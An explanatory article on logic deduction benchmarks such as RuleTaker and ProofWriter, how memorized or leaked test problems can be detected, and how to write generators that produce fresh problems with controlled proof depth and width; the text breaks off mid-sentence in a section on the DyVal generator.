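# Freshly generated deduction problems as a remedy for memorized logic benchmarks

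## Deduction problems, their proofs, and what a model could have memorized

A deduction problem consists of a short text stating some facts and rules, and a further statement whose truth the reader has to work out from them. Researchers use such problems to test whether language models can reason in several steps. They are useful because a computer program can generate hundreds of thousands of them and work out the correct answers, so nobody has to label them by hand. The Allen Institute for AI released two widely used collections, RuleTaker and ProofWriter, in 2020, and anyone can download them.

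Because the benchmarks are free to download, their problems can end up in the public text used to train language models. A model trained on a test problem may answer it correctly because it memorized the answer, and a researcher who looks inside that model for traces of the proof may find only traces of the memorized example. One remedy is to replace the old problems with new ones generated by a program. How much that helps depends on what the model memorized, which takes a few terms to describe precisely.

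### A small worked problem

Here is a problem in the style of those collections.

- Fact 1: Anne is cold.
- Fact 2: Anne is kind.
- Fact 3: Bob is rough.
- Rule 1: If someone is cold then they are quiet.
- Rule 2: If someone is quiet and kind then they are smart.
- Rule 3: If someone is rough then they are not quiet.
- Query: Anne is smart.

The facts and rules together make up the theory. The query is the statement that the solver has to judge, and the label is the correct verdict, in this case "true". Anne is cold, so by rule 1 she is quiet. She is quiet and also kind, so by rule 2 she is smart. The same proof drawn as a tree, with the query at the top:

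```
Anne is smart
└─ rule 2
   ├─ Anne is kind       (fact 2)
   └─ Anne is quiet
      └─ rule 1
         └─ Anne is cold (fact 1)
```

The depth of a proof is the number of inference steps on its longest path. This proof has depth two, and a query that repeats a stated fact has depth zero. The width of a step is the number of premises or sub-proofs it combines, which is two for the step that uses rule 2 and one for the step that uses rule 1. Fact 3 and rule 3 are distractors, meaning that the proof doesn't use them. Without distractors, every sentence in the text would belong to the proof, and a solver (or a researcher looking for the proof inside a model) could correctly identify the relevant sentences by listing them all.

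For other queries against the same theory, the label depends on how missing information is treated. Under the closed-world reading, any statement the theory cannot prove is false. Under the open-world reading, a statement is false only if the theory proves its negation, and it is unknown if the theory proves neither the statement nor its negation.

| Query | What the theory proves | Closed-world label | Open-world label |
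|---|---|---|---|
| Anne is smart | the query | true | true |
| Bob is quiet | the opposite | false | false |
| Bob is smart | neither | false | unknown |
| Bob is not smart | neither | true | unknown |

Kazemi, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *LAMBADA*, a paper on proof search with language models, call the three open-world labels proved, disproved and unknown.

The choice between closed-world and open-world reasoning also affects proofs. If the theory also contained the rule "If someone is rough and not kind then they are big", a closed-world reasoner would conclude that Bob is big. It treats "Bob is not kind" as established because nothing proves that Bob is kind, which logicians call negation as failure. The proof then depends on a statement that isn't in the text, and adding the fact "Bob is kind" would invalidate it, whereas in ordinary logic extra premises never undo a conclusion. An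 open-world reasoner can't apply the rule, so it answers "unknown". Test builders therefore have to choose one convention and tell the model which it is, because a model that answers "unknown" to a closed-world question may have reasoned correctly under the open-world convention.

### RuleTaker and ProofWriter

Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020) introduced RuleTaker in *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language*. They wanted to know whether a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, could learn to imitate a logic engine when the rules are given as English sentences. To test this, they wrote a generator, a program that produces deduction problems with their labels and proofs. A generator's sampler is the random procedure that determines how likely each problem is to be produced.

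The RuleTaker sampler generates each theory in logic and then translates it into English. It draws up to 16 facts and up to eight or nine rules (the paper's main text and its appendix differ by one). Half of the theories describe people and their attributes, and the other half describe animals, which also chase, eat, like or visit one another. The appendix lists only eight first names and fourteen attributes for the people, and ten animals, ten attributes and six verbs for the rest. Each theory uses only two to four of the names, so that its facts and rules have a fair chance of mentioning the same things. A rule has one or two conditions and a single conclusion, and refers to at most one unspecified "someone" or "something". One rule in five starts with a particular individual instead. In the half of the data that allows negation, a statement is negated with probability 0.2.

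A reasoner then applies the rules repeatedly until nothing new follows. The program discards a theory if it contradicts itself, if its rules form a cycle through negation, or if none of its conclusions reaches the target depth. The proofs are whatever the random facts and rules happen to support, and Clark and colleagues define the depth of a provable query as the depth of its shallowest proof. Many later generators instead start from a proof of the desired depth and use its leaves as the stated premises. *Certify What You Plant* (Juran, Kachler and Sileo, 2026) calls this planting.

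The program then generates the queries. For a target depth *d*, it picks one provable statement at each depth from 0 to *d* and negates a conclusion of the same depth to get a false one. It adds an equal number of queries from statements that the theory cannot prove. Half of those keep the closed-world label "false", and the program negates the other half to make their label "true". Each theory therefore has up to 4(*d* + 1) queries, or 24 at depth five, split evenly between true and false. Unprovable queries also get a depth number, based on how far a proof attempt runs before it fails, so "depth 3" in the original data does not always mean that a three-step proof exists.

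The program then writes the English, using three sentence patterns for the rules: "If someone is cold then they are quiet", "All cold people are quiet" and "Cold people are quiet". It also makes a few adjustments, such as using pronouns, so that the text reads more smoothly. The result is five datasets of 100,000 questions each, with maximum depths of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 5. Each is split 70/10/20 into training, development and test portions, and no theory appears in more than one portion.

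In *ProofWriter*, Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2020) trained a model to write out the proof along with the answer. They also found that some RuleTaker theories contained negated facts, which are redundant in a closed world and not allowed in Datalog, the logic-programming language that RuleTaker follows. Others contained circular negation that a faulty check had missed. So they generated the theories again, in closed-world and open-world versions, and the name ProofWriter now refers to both the model and this data. The data is in this sense already a regenerated RuleTaker, with the same distribution over the numbers of facts, rules and conditions.

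Each version again has five subsets of about 100,000 questions, but far fewer distinct theories. The deepest closed-world subset, D5, has 4,935 theories, with roughly twenty questions per theory, while the depth-zero subset has 27,020. Two smaller companion sets, both inherited from RuleTaker, depart from the templates. For ParaRules, crowdworkers reworded the sentences of about 2,000 theories ("Alan is round" might become part of a longer remark about Alan). For Birds-Electricity, people wrote the theories by hand.

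ProofWriter's annotation set it apart. Each provable question comes with all of its possible proofs, more than 3,000 for some D5 questions, and each theory comes with every proof of everything that follows from it. The proofs also include intermediate conclusions, such as "Anne is quiet" in the example above, which PRover, an earlier proof-generating system, left out.

This material is close to ideal for people who study the insides of models, because they know whether each sentence in the prompt belongs to a proof and how high in the tree it sits, without paying annotators. The proof sentences are hard to pick out because there are so many distractors; Juran and colleagues count 85 to 90 percent of the facts in ProofWriter theories as unused. Hou, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Mechanistic Interpretation of Multi-Step Reasoning Capabilities of Language Models*, used ProofWriter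 to test whether a model reasons its way to an answer or recalls it. They tried to reconstruct the proof tree from the model's attention weights, which set how much each word draws on the words before it. The dataset has stayed in use for such work, and *Improving Chain-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning via Attention-Aware Intervention* (2026) uses a sample of it to sort the attention patterns of Qwen3-8B, a much newer model, into types.

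The standard tool for such readings is the probe, a small classifier that a researcher trains on a model's internal values to predict some property of the input. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes a model *f* that turns a text *x* into intermediate values *f*ₗ(*x*) at layer *l*, and a probe *g* that maps those values to a property *z*. The values can be activations or attention weights, and *z* might be whether a sentence is a premise of the last step. If the probe predicts *z* well on texts it has not seen, the internal values carry information about *z*. This does not show that the model uses the information to reach its answer, because the researcher trains the probe separately and scores it without using the model's output. The score also depends on the probe and its training data. A flexible probe can score well by memorizing patterns in its training examples.

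### Three things a model can have stored

Contamination is the presence of test problems, or close equivalents, in a model's training data, but it is hard to define what counts as a close equivalent. The survey *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) distinguishes exact contamination, where the training data contain a duplicate of the test item, from syntactic contamination, where they contain a reworded version, and notes that researchers disagree about whether the latter should count. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, extend the idea to "semantic duplicates", which are training examples with the same logical core as a test item, whatever their wording, so that learning to solve one is enough to solve the other.

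Deduction problems fit this last definition worryingly well. If we change Anne to Fiona and replace "cold", "quiet", "kind" and "smart" with four other adjectives throughout, the new version shares hardly any content words with the original but is still the same problem. A model that had stored the original and its solution, in any form that survives the renaming, would not need to deduce anything to solve the new version. Stored problems, whether verbatim or reworded, are the most obvious thing a model can carry over from its training data.

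A model can also have memorized the wording. Three rule patterns and fourteen adjectives cover every sentence about people in RuleTaker, and a model that has seen thousands of such sentences can immediately recognize "Cold people are quiet" as a rule to apply to Anne. This doesn't give away any answers, but it spares the model the work of interpreting the sentences, and the model might do worse on the same logic in unfamiliar words. According to *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026), prior exposure becomes contamination when it lets a system reach its score by some means other than the ability the tester claims to measure. Familiar wording is therefore a problem if the claim is about deduction from English in general, but not if it is only that a model can handle ProofWriter's own English.

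The statistical patterns left by the sampler are the least visible of the three. In RuleTaker's depth-zero subset, for example, the theories contain rules and use the same logic as the other subsets, but by construction no query is about a derived conclusion. A positive query is therefore true exactly when the same sentence appears in the text, and a plain text search can answer every question. The deeper subsets have no shortcut this simple, but the sampler still uses fixed probabilities for the number of conditions, the share of negations and the reuse of names, and a filter then keeps only theories of sufficient depth. Any of these could leave a pattern that correlates with the label or with a sentence's place in the proof.

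*Pushing the Limits of Rule Reasoning in Transformers through Natural Language Satisfiability* (2021) uses the RuleTaker language to express random instances of 3SAT, the classic hard problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values meets every condition in a list. The sentences follow the same grammar as RuleTaker's, but generating the problems differently changes which problems appear and which shortcuts might work on them, so these features don't come from the logic itself.

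Memorized wording and memorized sampler habits can look alike from the outside, because both would raise a model's score on unseen problems from the same benchmark and do little for it elsewhere. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalization when it comes from training on duplicates of other items in the benchmark. Angulo and colleagues group both kinds of memorization under "distributional" contamination, which they distinguish from "direct" contamination by the test item itself. The distinction between wording and sampler habits is still useful to someone writing a generator, because they sit in different parts of the program, and replacing the word lists and sentence patterns does not change the sampler, or vice versa.

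Of the three, a freshly generated problem seems to remove only the stored problem. RuleTaker's own split, which shares no theory between training and test portions, guards only against stored problems, and running the same program with a new random seed would seem to offer the same protection on a larger scale. Angulo and colleagues are more hopeful. They list regeneration from a published generator among the remedies for distributional contamination, though they consider the contamination controlled only when the evaluator also reports how far the score moves between the original items and the transformed ones. But if the new problems come from the old sampler, that comparison cannot detect a pattern that both sets share. A probe has the same limitation, since it may have learned where premises tend to appear in the text from hundreds of problems by one sampler, and would find them in the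 same places in a fresh batch.

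## Finding out whether a public logic dataset has leaked

Before replacing ProofWriter, a tester should try to find out whether the model has already seen it. If the training data are public, the tester can search them for the benchmark's text. If they are closed, as for most of the strongest models, the tester can only study how the model behaves. Sainz, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2024) call these data-based and model-based approaches in *Data Contamination Report from the 2024 CONDA Shared Task*, and compiled 566 reports of both kinds in a public registry. Most of the checks look for stored problems. Renaming the vocabulary also gives some evidence about memorized wording, but none of the checks detects regularities in how a sampler generates problems.

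### Matching word sequences

The simplest search looks for runs of text that occur in both the benchmark and the training corpus. One common rule, which OpenAI used for GPT-3, flags a test item if it shares a run of 13 consecutive words with the training data. For GPT-4, OpenAI looked for shared runs of 50 characters instead. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, turn the 50-character version into a graded score. They cut a 50-character window out of the test item at the start of each word and calculate how many of the windows occur anywhere in the corpus:

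η = (windows found in the corpus) / (all windows in the item)

An item is clean if η is below 20 percent, suspicious from 20 percent up to 80, and dirty at 80 percent or more.

Xu and colleagues built a compressed index that makes such searches practical on 46 terabytes of text, most of it from the web, and ran 24 benchmarks through it. They found that 27.7 percent of the sampled questions from MMLU, a widely used knowledge test, were dirty in DCLM-baseline, a filtered web corpus. For 82.6 percent of all dirty items in that corpus, the question appeared with its correct answer in the benchmark's own format. Another 10.9 percent appeared without the answer, a milder leak because the model would still have to work it out. About 1 percent were false alarms, mostly short questions that matched unrelated text.

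The search is exact and case-sensitive, so small edits can hide a copy. Suppose a corpus contains the facts and rules about Anne and Bob from the previous section, word for word but without the numbering. That text has 27 windows. If the tester's version only changes "Anne" to "Fiona", 23 windows still match (85 percent), and the item counts as dirty. If it instead replaces "quiet" with "young" throughout, 10 match (37 percent), and the item counts as suspicious. If it changes "Anne" and also replaces "cold", "quiet", "kind" and "smart", no windows match and the item counts as clean, even though the deduction is the same.

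The 13-word rule can also flag a leak in this kind of data when there isn't one. "If someone is cold then they are quiet. If someone is kind then" is 13 words long, and only its three adjectives vary. RuleTaker's fourteen adjectives allow about 2,500 versions of that run, so among thousands of theories, some will share one by chance while posing different problems. A match between two templated datasets should therefore be checked before anyone calls it a leak.

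### A ProofWriter leak in Greek

The clearest documented leak of ProofWriter comes from August 2026. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned open models from Alibaba, OpenAI and NVIDIA to reason in Greek and tested them on mathematics, commonsense and logic. The logic test used 450 problems from a Greek version of ProofWriter. Under the 13-word rule, 175 of them (38.9 percent) shared a run with the fine-tuning data. The mathematics and commonsense tests had no matches.

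The leak occurred because they had drawn the logic test and part of the fine-tuning data from the same pool of ProofWriter problems. Their script checked the other sources for overlap but skipped this pool because they had assumed it was only for evaluation. They later applied the same filter to the whole pool, which removed 782 problems (about 59 percent) that overlapped with the training data and left 544.

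Removing the overlapping items from the 450-problem test changed individual models' scores by 0.7 to 22.2 points. Kirouane and Petrocheilos take this variation as a sign that some models had memorized more than others. That is plausible, and a 22-point shift is big enough to reverse most comparisons between models. But the removal also shrank the test to 275 problems, which may have been harder or easier than those removed. The logic score is the average of the success rates on the three labels (true, false and unknown), and the rarest label makes up only about an eighth of the full pool, so a few items with that label can shift the score noticeably. To isolate memorization, one would want to give both versions of the test to a model that had trained on neither.

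It is also unclear what the models could have memorized. If a random split puts some of a theory's questions in training and others in the test, the model would have practised on the same facts and rules without seeing the answer to the test question. A 13-word match doesn't distinguish this case from one where the entire problem has leaked, or one where two theories happen to contain similar sentences.

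The search covered only the fine-tuning data, so it can't show whether the base models' pretraining data included ProofWriter in English. A search of the Greek text would not have found an English copy anyway, so Kirouane and Petrocheilos recommend checking every language in the training data. They checked the English part of their own data against their English tests and found no matches.

They also found a form of familiarity that no overlap search can detect. To enlarge the mathematics test, they had a commercial language model translate English problems into Greek, and a model from the same family had written much of their fine-tuning data. The original Qwen model scored 4.9 points lower on these translations than on comparable problems translated by people, while three fine-tuned versions scored between 1.1 and 2.8 points higher. The fine-tuned models already knew this style of Greek,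 even though the problems were new to them. The same could happen if a language model rewords generated logic problems and the model being tested was trained on that language model's output.

### Searching by meaning

Researchers use embeddings to find reworded copies of test items. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text, so that texts with similar content get similar lists. Researchers compute an embedding for every test item and every training example, rank the training examples by similarity to each test item, and inspect the closest ones.

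Spiesberger and colleagues did this for Olmo 3, a model from the Allen Institute for AI whose training data are public. They embedded all the data from the later training stages and a 1 percent sample of the pretraining data. One of their four benchmarks was ZebraLogic, a set of 1,000 grid puzzles in which the solver uses clues to work out who lives in which house, who owns which pet, and so on. They examined the ten closest training examples for each puzzle.

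At least 49.5 percent of the ZebraLogic puzzles had an exact copy in Olmo 3's data for reinforcement learning, the last stage of training, in which the model attempts problems and receives a reward for correct answers. For grids of 4×4 and larger, the share was at least 70 percent. This is surprising because Olmo 3's developers had tried to remove test data from their training sets, and ZebraLogic was one of the benchmarks they reported results on.

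It is harder to say how much the leak helped. Olmo 3 scored 18 percent on ZebraLogic after supervised fine-tuning, 28.4 percent after training on preferred and rejected answers, and 32.9 percent after reinforcement learning. Spiesberger and colleagues found no copies of the puzzles in the preference data, so they attribute the first rise to better general reasoning. They think the second rise is probably due to training on the puzzles themselves.

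There are reasons to doubt that last attribution. At least half of the puzzles were in the training data, yet the model solved only a third of them, so it had not memorized the solution to every puzzle it was trained on. In *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) added test questions to the reinforcement learning stage of a model that had already had extensive fine-tuning. On mathematics and science benchmarks, this made no significant difference compared with reinforcement learning on clean data. Some of Olmo 3's last 4.5 points may therefore have come from ordinary practice.

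An exact text search would have found the ZebraLogic copies too. Embeddings were more useful on CodeForces, a set of programming problems. A language model judged that 77.5 percent of these problems had an equivalent among their 100 closest training examples. The figure fell to 28.4 percent when Spiesberger and colleagues considered only the single closest example, so the measured rate depends heavily on how many examples the searcher checks.

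Searching a small sample of a pretraining corpus can miss a leaked puzzle. If the puzzle occurs 50 times in the corpus, a random 1 percent sample has only about a 40 percent chance of containing a copy, so finding none is weak evidence that the corpus is clean.

Embedding search is also less reliable for deduction problems, because embeddings reflect topic and wording as well as logic. Two RuleTaker theories about Anne would probably have very similar embeddings even if their rules differed, while the embeddings of a theory and a copy of it with new names and adjectives might be much less similar. A searcher would have to compare the rules to tell which pair shares a proof.

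### Renaming the vocabulary

When a model's training data are not public, a tester can change the words in the problems and see whether the score drops. McGinness and Baumgartner (2025), in *Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?*, did this with PrOntoQA, a program that generates true-or-false problems from statements such as "Each sheep is a feline". They replaced every category name, property and proper name in the program with words it had not used before ("animal" became "angel", for example) and generated new problems.

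They gave these to Gemini 2.5 Pro with four different prompts. They also had three small models translate the sentences into formal notation, and an automated solver called Z3 then did the deduction.

| Model and method | Original words, % correct | New words, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, question only | 89.7 | 99.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, asked to reason step by step | 98.7 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, one worked example | 99.3 | 99.7 |
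| Gemini 2.5 Pro, told to reason from facts to query | 100 | 100 |
| Phi4 14B with Z3 | 100 | 99.3 |
| Gemma3 12B with Z3 | 100 | 100 |
| Falcon3 10B with Z3 | 99.7 | 93.0 |

Gemini's 89.7 is odd because the main results in the same paper give 98.7 for the question-only prompt. Its score did not fall with either figure. Falcon3 10B's score did fall, by about 20 more errors if each set had 300 problems, as in the main experiment. McGinness and Baumgartner conclude that contamination affected Falcon3 but not the others.

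But Falcon3 was not doing any deduction, so its score fell because it translated the sentences less well. PrOntoQA also generates its problems on demand, so the model is unlikely to have scored high on the original words by memorizing whole problems. The drop fits memorized wording better. The new words may instead have been harder for this model, although they gave Phi4 and Gemma3 hardly any trouble.

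Gemini's result is only partly reassuring, because a model that can solve nearly every problem by reasoning gains almost nothing from memory, and removing that memory will not lower its score. The problems have to be hard enough that the model fails some of them. Even then, a model would pass this check if it had memorized a problem in a form that still works after renaming.

Renaming would be harder to interpret on ProofWriter. Its original problems are fixed, so a drop in accuracy could mean either that the model memorized them or that it relies on familiar wording. A third set, with new problems in the old vocabulary, would help separate these explanations. The sets also need to be large, because with 300 independent problems in each and accuracy around 90 percent, a gap of less than about five points could easily be chance.

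### What later training does to the evidence

Other model-based methods test for memorization more directly. Some prompt the model to reproduce a test item word for word. Others compare the probability the model assigns to the test items with the probability it assigns to similar unseen text, assuming that memorized text will get an unusually high probability.

Wang and colleagues tested ten methods for detecting leaked questions. They fine-tuned a model on half of the questions from several benchmarks, together with worked answers from a stronger model, and checked whether the methods could tell that half from the other. Several could at first, but most got worse after the model was trained further with reinforcement learning on clean data. One method, which uses the model's average error in predicting the text, fell from 75 to 61 on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. The model's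 benchmark scores still stayed about seven points higher than those of a model fine-tuned on clean data.

Forgetting can't be the whole explanation, since the model kept its advantage and further fine-tuning on clean data did not hide the evidence. Wang and colleagues trace the effect to a component of many reinforcement learning methods that limits how strongly any one attempt can change the model. Adding this component to a simpler training method that had left the evidence intact also made detection harder.

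They also contaminated finished reasoning models as a final step, and nearly all the detection methods did little better than guessing. The models had become more confident on both the leaked questions and unseen questions of the same kind, so the two sets looked alike. Detection may be even harder for ProofWriter, because templated logic problems resemble one another much more closely than competition mathematics problems do.

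Later training can also remove the benefit of a leak. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) inserted benchmark questions into the pretraining data of small models, up to 144 times each. In a model with 124 million parameters, the advantage on those questions disappeared after enough further training on clean text. They also trained OLMo-7B, an earlier open model, on benchmark questions four times partway through its pretraining, which raised its accuracy by 17 points on average. After 13 percent of the remaining pretraining, that gain had shrunk by 87 percent, to about two points.

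A copy of the dataset in the pretraining data may have no effect on the final score, especially if the model saw it early. When the copy is in a later training stage, much less training follows to dilute its effect. The Greek ProofWriter and ZebraLogic leaks both happened in later stages, which is a good reason to check fine-tuning and reinforcement learning data first.

### What is known about ProofWriter and RuleTaker

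The Greek case is a documented leak of ProofWriter into one fine-tuning set. It is not known whether ProofWriter or RuleTaker is also in general pretraining corpora, or in instruction-tuning collections such as Flan and Super-NaturalInstructions, which combine many existing datasets. Neither dataset is among Xu and colleagues' 24 benchmarks or Spiesberger and colleagues' four.

The registry that Sainz and colleagues describe lists neither dataset in its summary of contaminated pretraining corpora, and neither is among the 14 test sets reported for models trained on Flan. But the registry contains only what its 23 contributors chose to submit, so a missing entry may just mean that nobody checked.

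Free availability is a reason to suspect that these datasets have leaked, but it is a poor guide on its own. HellaSwag and WinoGrande, two commonsense benchmarks, are just as public, and Xu and colleagues found no dirty items among 1,000 from each in any of the four corpora for which they report results. But the registry lists both as present in Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, so the answer also depends on the method and on which part of the web someone searches.

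Xu and colleagues traced some of the copies they found to newer datasets built from a benchmark, and others to papers and blog posts that quote a test item as an example. ProofWriter could leak in either way. Quoted examples would expose a handful of problems, but a training collection that included the dataset could expose thousands.

A tester could partly check for leakage with little effort, because Xu and colleagues offer a public search page and an API for their index. Searching for a few hundred ProofWriter theories would show whether exact copies are common in the indexed corpora. The search would not cover reworded copies, closed training data, or instruction-tuning sets that developers assemble directly from the original files.

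## Writing a generator with controlled depth and width

A tester who finds that a benchmark has leaked into a model's training data, or can't rule it out, can write a program that generates new problems. The program has to produce a text, the correct label and, for work on a model's internals, a proof. Existing generators differ mainly in which of these they create first. RuleTaker's generator starts with the facts and rules, while most later ones start with the proof because that makes the proof's depth and width easier to control.

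### Sampling facts and rules, then solving

The main advantage of RuleTaker's approach is that the solver computes the label from the finished theory, so the label is correct as long as the solver is. The solver can also look for every proof of the query, so the generator can record the depth of the shallowest one.

The disadvantage is that the tester can't choose a depth or a number of premises in advance. Morishita, Morio and colleagues (2023) point out in *Learning Deductive Reasoning from Synthetic Corpus based on Formal Logic* that this is because proofs turn up in random theories only by chance. RuleTaker gets around this by discarding theories that are too shallow. The tester can't choose the inference rules either, because the solver determines them.

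*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) still uses this approach. Its generator builds each premise and query as a random formula, by picking a logical operator and filling in its parts, and a theorem prover called Athena then finds the proofs. The raw proofs can run to many thousands of lines because they include the dead ends of the search, so another program removes these. The recorded proof therefore depends on the prover and the clean-up as well as on the problem, which matters when comparing a model's internals with it. The same is true when problems are sampled from a handwritten grammar, as in *Scaling Synthetic Logical Reasoning Datasets with Context-Sensitive Declarative Grammars* (2024), because that generator does not start from a proof either.

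### Sampling a proof and stating its leaves

PrOntoQA, the generator from the renaming test in the previous section, starts with a proof. In 2023, Saparov, Pang and colleagues, in *Testing the General Deductive Reasoning Capacity of Large Language Models*, described its procedure and extended it. The original works like this:

1. Create a set of categories in which each belongs to at most one larger category.
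2. Pick a starting category at random and move up *k* links, where *k* is the desired depth.
3. Write every link as a sentence, such as "Every brimpus is a grimpus".
4. Write the *k* moves as the proof.

This gives exact control over depth, but the width is always one. The extended version, PrOntoQA-OOD, uses rules with several conditions. For a width of three, it generates a rule such as "Everything that is a wumpus, a jompus, and a tumpus is a lorpus" and states that Polly is all three. Being a lorpus can then be a condition of another rule, which makes the proof one level deeper. The generator also covers "or", "not", proof by cases and proof by contradiction, but it fixes the depth of the last two at one because nested versions are hard even for people to follow. A separate recursive procedure mixes different kinds of inference in one proof, with the tester setting only a minimum depth.

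Saparov and colleagues also changed the distractors. If "All cats are feline" is the only sentence about cats, a model can follow it even if it can't tell which sentences lead to the conclusion. They therefore added a competing sentence for each step, such as "All cats are graceful", whereas the original PrOntoQA added only one per problem. The category names are invented to prevent a model from using facts about real cats.

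Morishita and colleagues' generator, FLD, starts a proof tree with one randomly chosen inference and extends it in two directions. A forward step adds an inference on top that uses the current conclusion as one of its premises. A backward step picks a premise at the bottom of the tree and adds an inference that proves it. The number of forward steps is meant to control the depth, and the number of backward steps is meant to control the number of premises. But a backward step can also deepen the proof if it extends the lowest premise, so it is safer to measure the depth of the finished tree.

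FLD then turns the tree into a problem. The stated facts are the premises at the bottom of the tree plus some distractors. The query is the conclusion at the top if the label is "proved", and the negation of that conclusion if the label is "disproved". For "unknown", the generator removes some premises at random. A distractor could in principle make up for the missing premises, so a careful tester would run a solver on these problems too.

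FLD uses three kinds of distractor. Some resemble a real premise in logical form. For example, if the proof uses "if A and B then C", the generator might add "if not-A and B then C". Others change one word of a real sentence. The rest are the premises of an unrelated proof tree, which lead a solver to a conclusion irrelevant to the question.

Morishita, Morio and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Principled Synthetic Logic Corpus*, extended the generator and called the result FLD×2. Their comparison with earlier data shows how far the settings have moved since RuleTaker:

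| | RuleTaker | FLD | FLD×2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary (words) | up to 100 | about 15,000 | about 100,000 |
| Kinds of inference | 2 | 13 | about 50 |
| Steps in a proof | 1–5 | 1–8 | 1–8 |
| Wordings per formula | a few | 10–100 | more than FLD |

FLD×2 also has harder distractors. If the proof uses "if F then H", the text may also contain "if F and G then H" without establishing G, so a careless reader might apply the wrong rule.

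Some evidence on which of these settings matter comes from training rather than testing. Morishita and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on FLD×2 and on versions with one feature removed, then averaged its scores on a set of other logic benchmarks. The average was 52.2 with the full version, 49.9 without distractors, and 50.4 with only two kinds of inference. Reducing the vocabulary to 100 words made no difference (52.2), and neither did using a single wording per formula. The differences are small, but they suggest that a generator with a huge vocabulary and the old proof structures would teach a model little new. A large vocabulary may still be useful in a test, where it is meant to keep the model from relying on familiar sentences.

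### Building backward from the query

The generator behind ProloNg, a benchmark from October 2026, starts with the query and works down to the facts. Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim (2026), in *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog*, present the problems as code in Prolog, a logic programming language, to avoid ambiguous English and stop models from using outside knowledge. Given a query and a target depth *N*, the generator does the following:

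1. If *N* is 0, state the query as a fact and stop.
2. Otherwise, write a rule that has the query as its conclusion and a random number of conditions, most often two.
3. Assign one condition a depth of *N* − 1 and each of the others a random depth from 0 to *N* − 1.
4. Repeat the procedure for each condition, treating it as the new query.

At least one path is therefore exactly *N* steps long. Each predicate (a property or relation, such as "is quiet") has only one rule, so the solver never has to choose between rules or backtrack.

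In *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) train models on problems from ScaleLogic, a generator that also works backward but produces multiple-choice questions in English. It builds a separate proof tree for each candidate answer, then breaks all but one by picking a random premise or rule in each and either deleting it or changing an "is" in it to "is not". The model has to find the only candidate that still follows. Every new condition uses a predicate that appears nowhere else, so each candidate starts with only one possible proof, and one break makes it unprovable.

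This guarantee is unusual. According to Juran and colleagues, generators that plant a proof don't check which of its steps are required. A later section covers this problem.

### A problem of depth two, made by hand

Suppose we want a problem with depth two and width two, and the query is "Tessa is proud". Working backward, we first write a rule with two conditions: if someone is loud and tall then they are proud. One condition has to have depth one, so we choose "loud" and write another rule: if someone is wet and late then they are loud. For "tall" we draw a random depth of 0 or 1 and get 0, so it becomes a fact. The planted proof is now complete:

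```
Tessa is proud
└─ rule 1
   ├─ Tessa is tall        (fact 1)
   └─ Tessa is loud
      └─ rule 2
         ├─ Tessa is wet   (fact 2)
         └─ Tessa is late  (fact 3)
```

Next come the distractors. One new rule should apply to Tessa but lead nowhere useful, and another should lead to "proud" but lack a condition. We also add a fact about a second person, Omar, which we'll need shortly. The full problem is:

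- Fact 1: Tessa is tall.
- Fact 2: Tessa is wet.
- Fact 3: Tessa is late.
- Fact 4: Tessa is thin.
- Fact 5: Omar is wet.
- Rule 1: If someone is loud and tall then they are proud.
- Rule 2: If someone is wet and late then they are loud.
- Rule 3: If someone is wet and thin then they are sad.
- Rule 4: If someone is late and rich then they are proud.
- Query: Tessa is proud.

To make an unprovable twin, we change fact 3 to "Omar is late". Both versions then have the same number of sentences and mention the same two people. Deleting fact 3 would make every unprovable problem one sentence shorter than its provable twin.

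The last step is to run a solver on both versions. Like RuleTaker's reasoner, it works in rounds until nothing new follows.

| Round | Original | Twin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tessa is loud (rule 2), Tessa is sad (rule 3) | Tessa is sad (rule 3), Omar is loud (rule 2) |
| 2 | Tessa is proud (rule 1) | nothing new |
| 3 | nothing new | |

In the original, the query appears in round 2, so the label is "true" and the shallowest proof has depth two. The query never appears in the twin, so the twin's label is "false" in a closed world. In an open world the label is "unknown", because no rule has "not proud" as its conclusion.

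We built the proof ourselves, but this check still catches a common mistake. If rule 3 had ended in "proud" instead of "sad", Tessa would be proud after a single step in both versions, so the original would have the wrong depth and the twin would have the wrong label. A program that picks distractors at random from a small vocabulary will eventually make this mistake.

The twin still isn't perfect, because the text has four facts about Tessa when the query is provable and three when it isn't. Al-Negheimish and colleagues avoid this by using one text for both queries. They copy all the facts for a second set of objects and change one constant in one of the copied facts, so that the query about the first set is provable and the query about the second is not. They confirm every label with a standard Prolog interpreter, which takes about half a second for the largest programs. A later section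 covers whether a model could guess labels from other features, such as those left by choosing the rules or the labels first.

### Putting a graph into words

DyVal, an influential generator from 2023, treats a problem as a graph. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *DyVal*, use directed acyclic graphs, in which arrows connect the nodes and never lead back to where they started. For logic problems the graph is a tree. The generator gives each node at the bottom a random value, true or false, and each node above it a random operation (AND, OR or NOT). It then computes the values upward and describes the nodes one at a time, in an order that the tester chooses:

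- aaa is True.
- aab is True.
- (aaa and aab) -> aac.

The model must give the value of the node at the top. If the condition of an arrow is false, the conclusion counts as undetermined. Computing the label takes almost no computation, and the tester can set the depth and width directly and add extra links or irrelevant descriptions. But each node's description includes the exact rule for computing it, so the model has to evaluate an expression rather than search for a proof.

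Zhu and colleagues calculate how often such a generator repeats itself. If the tree has depth *d* (counted in levels of nodes, so one more than the number of inference steps) and width *w*, and the generator chooses among *k* operations and *n* starting values, the probability that two trees are identical is

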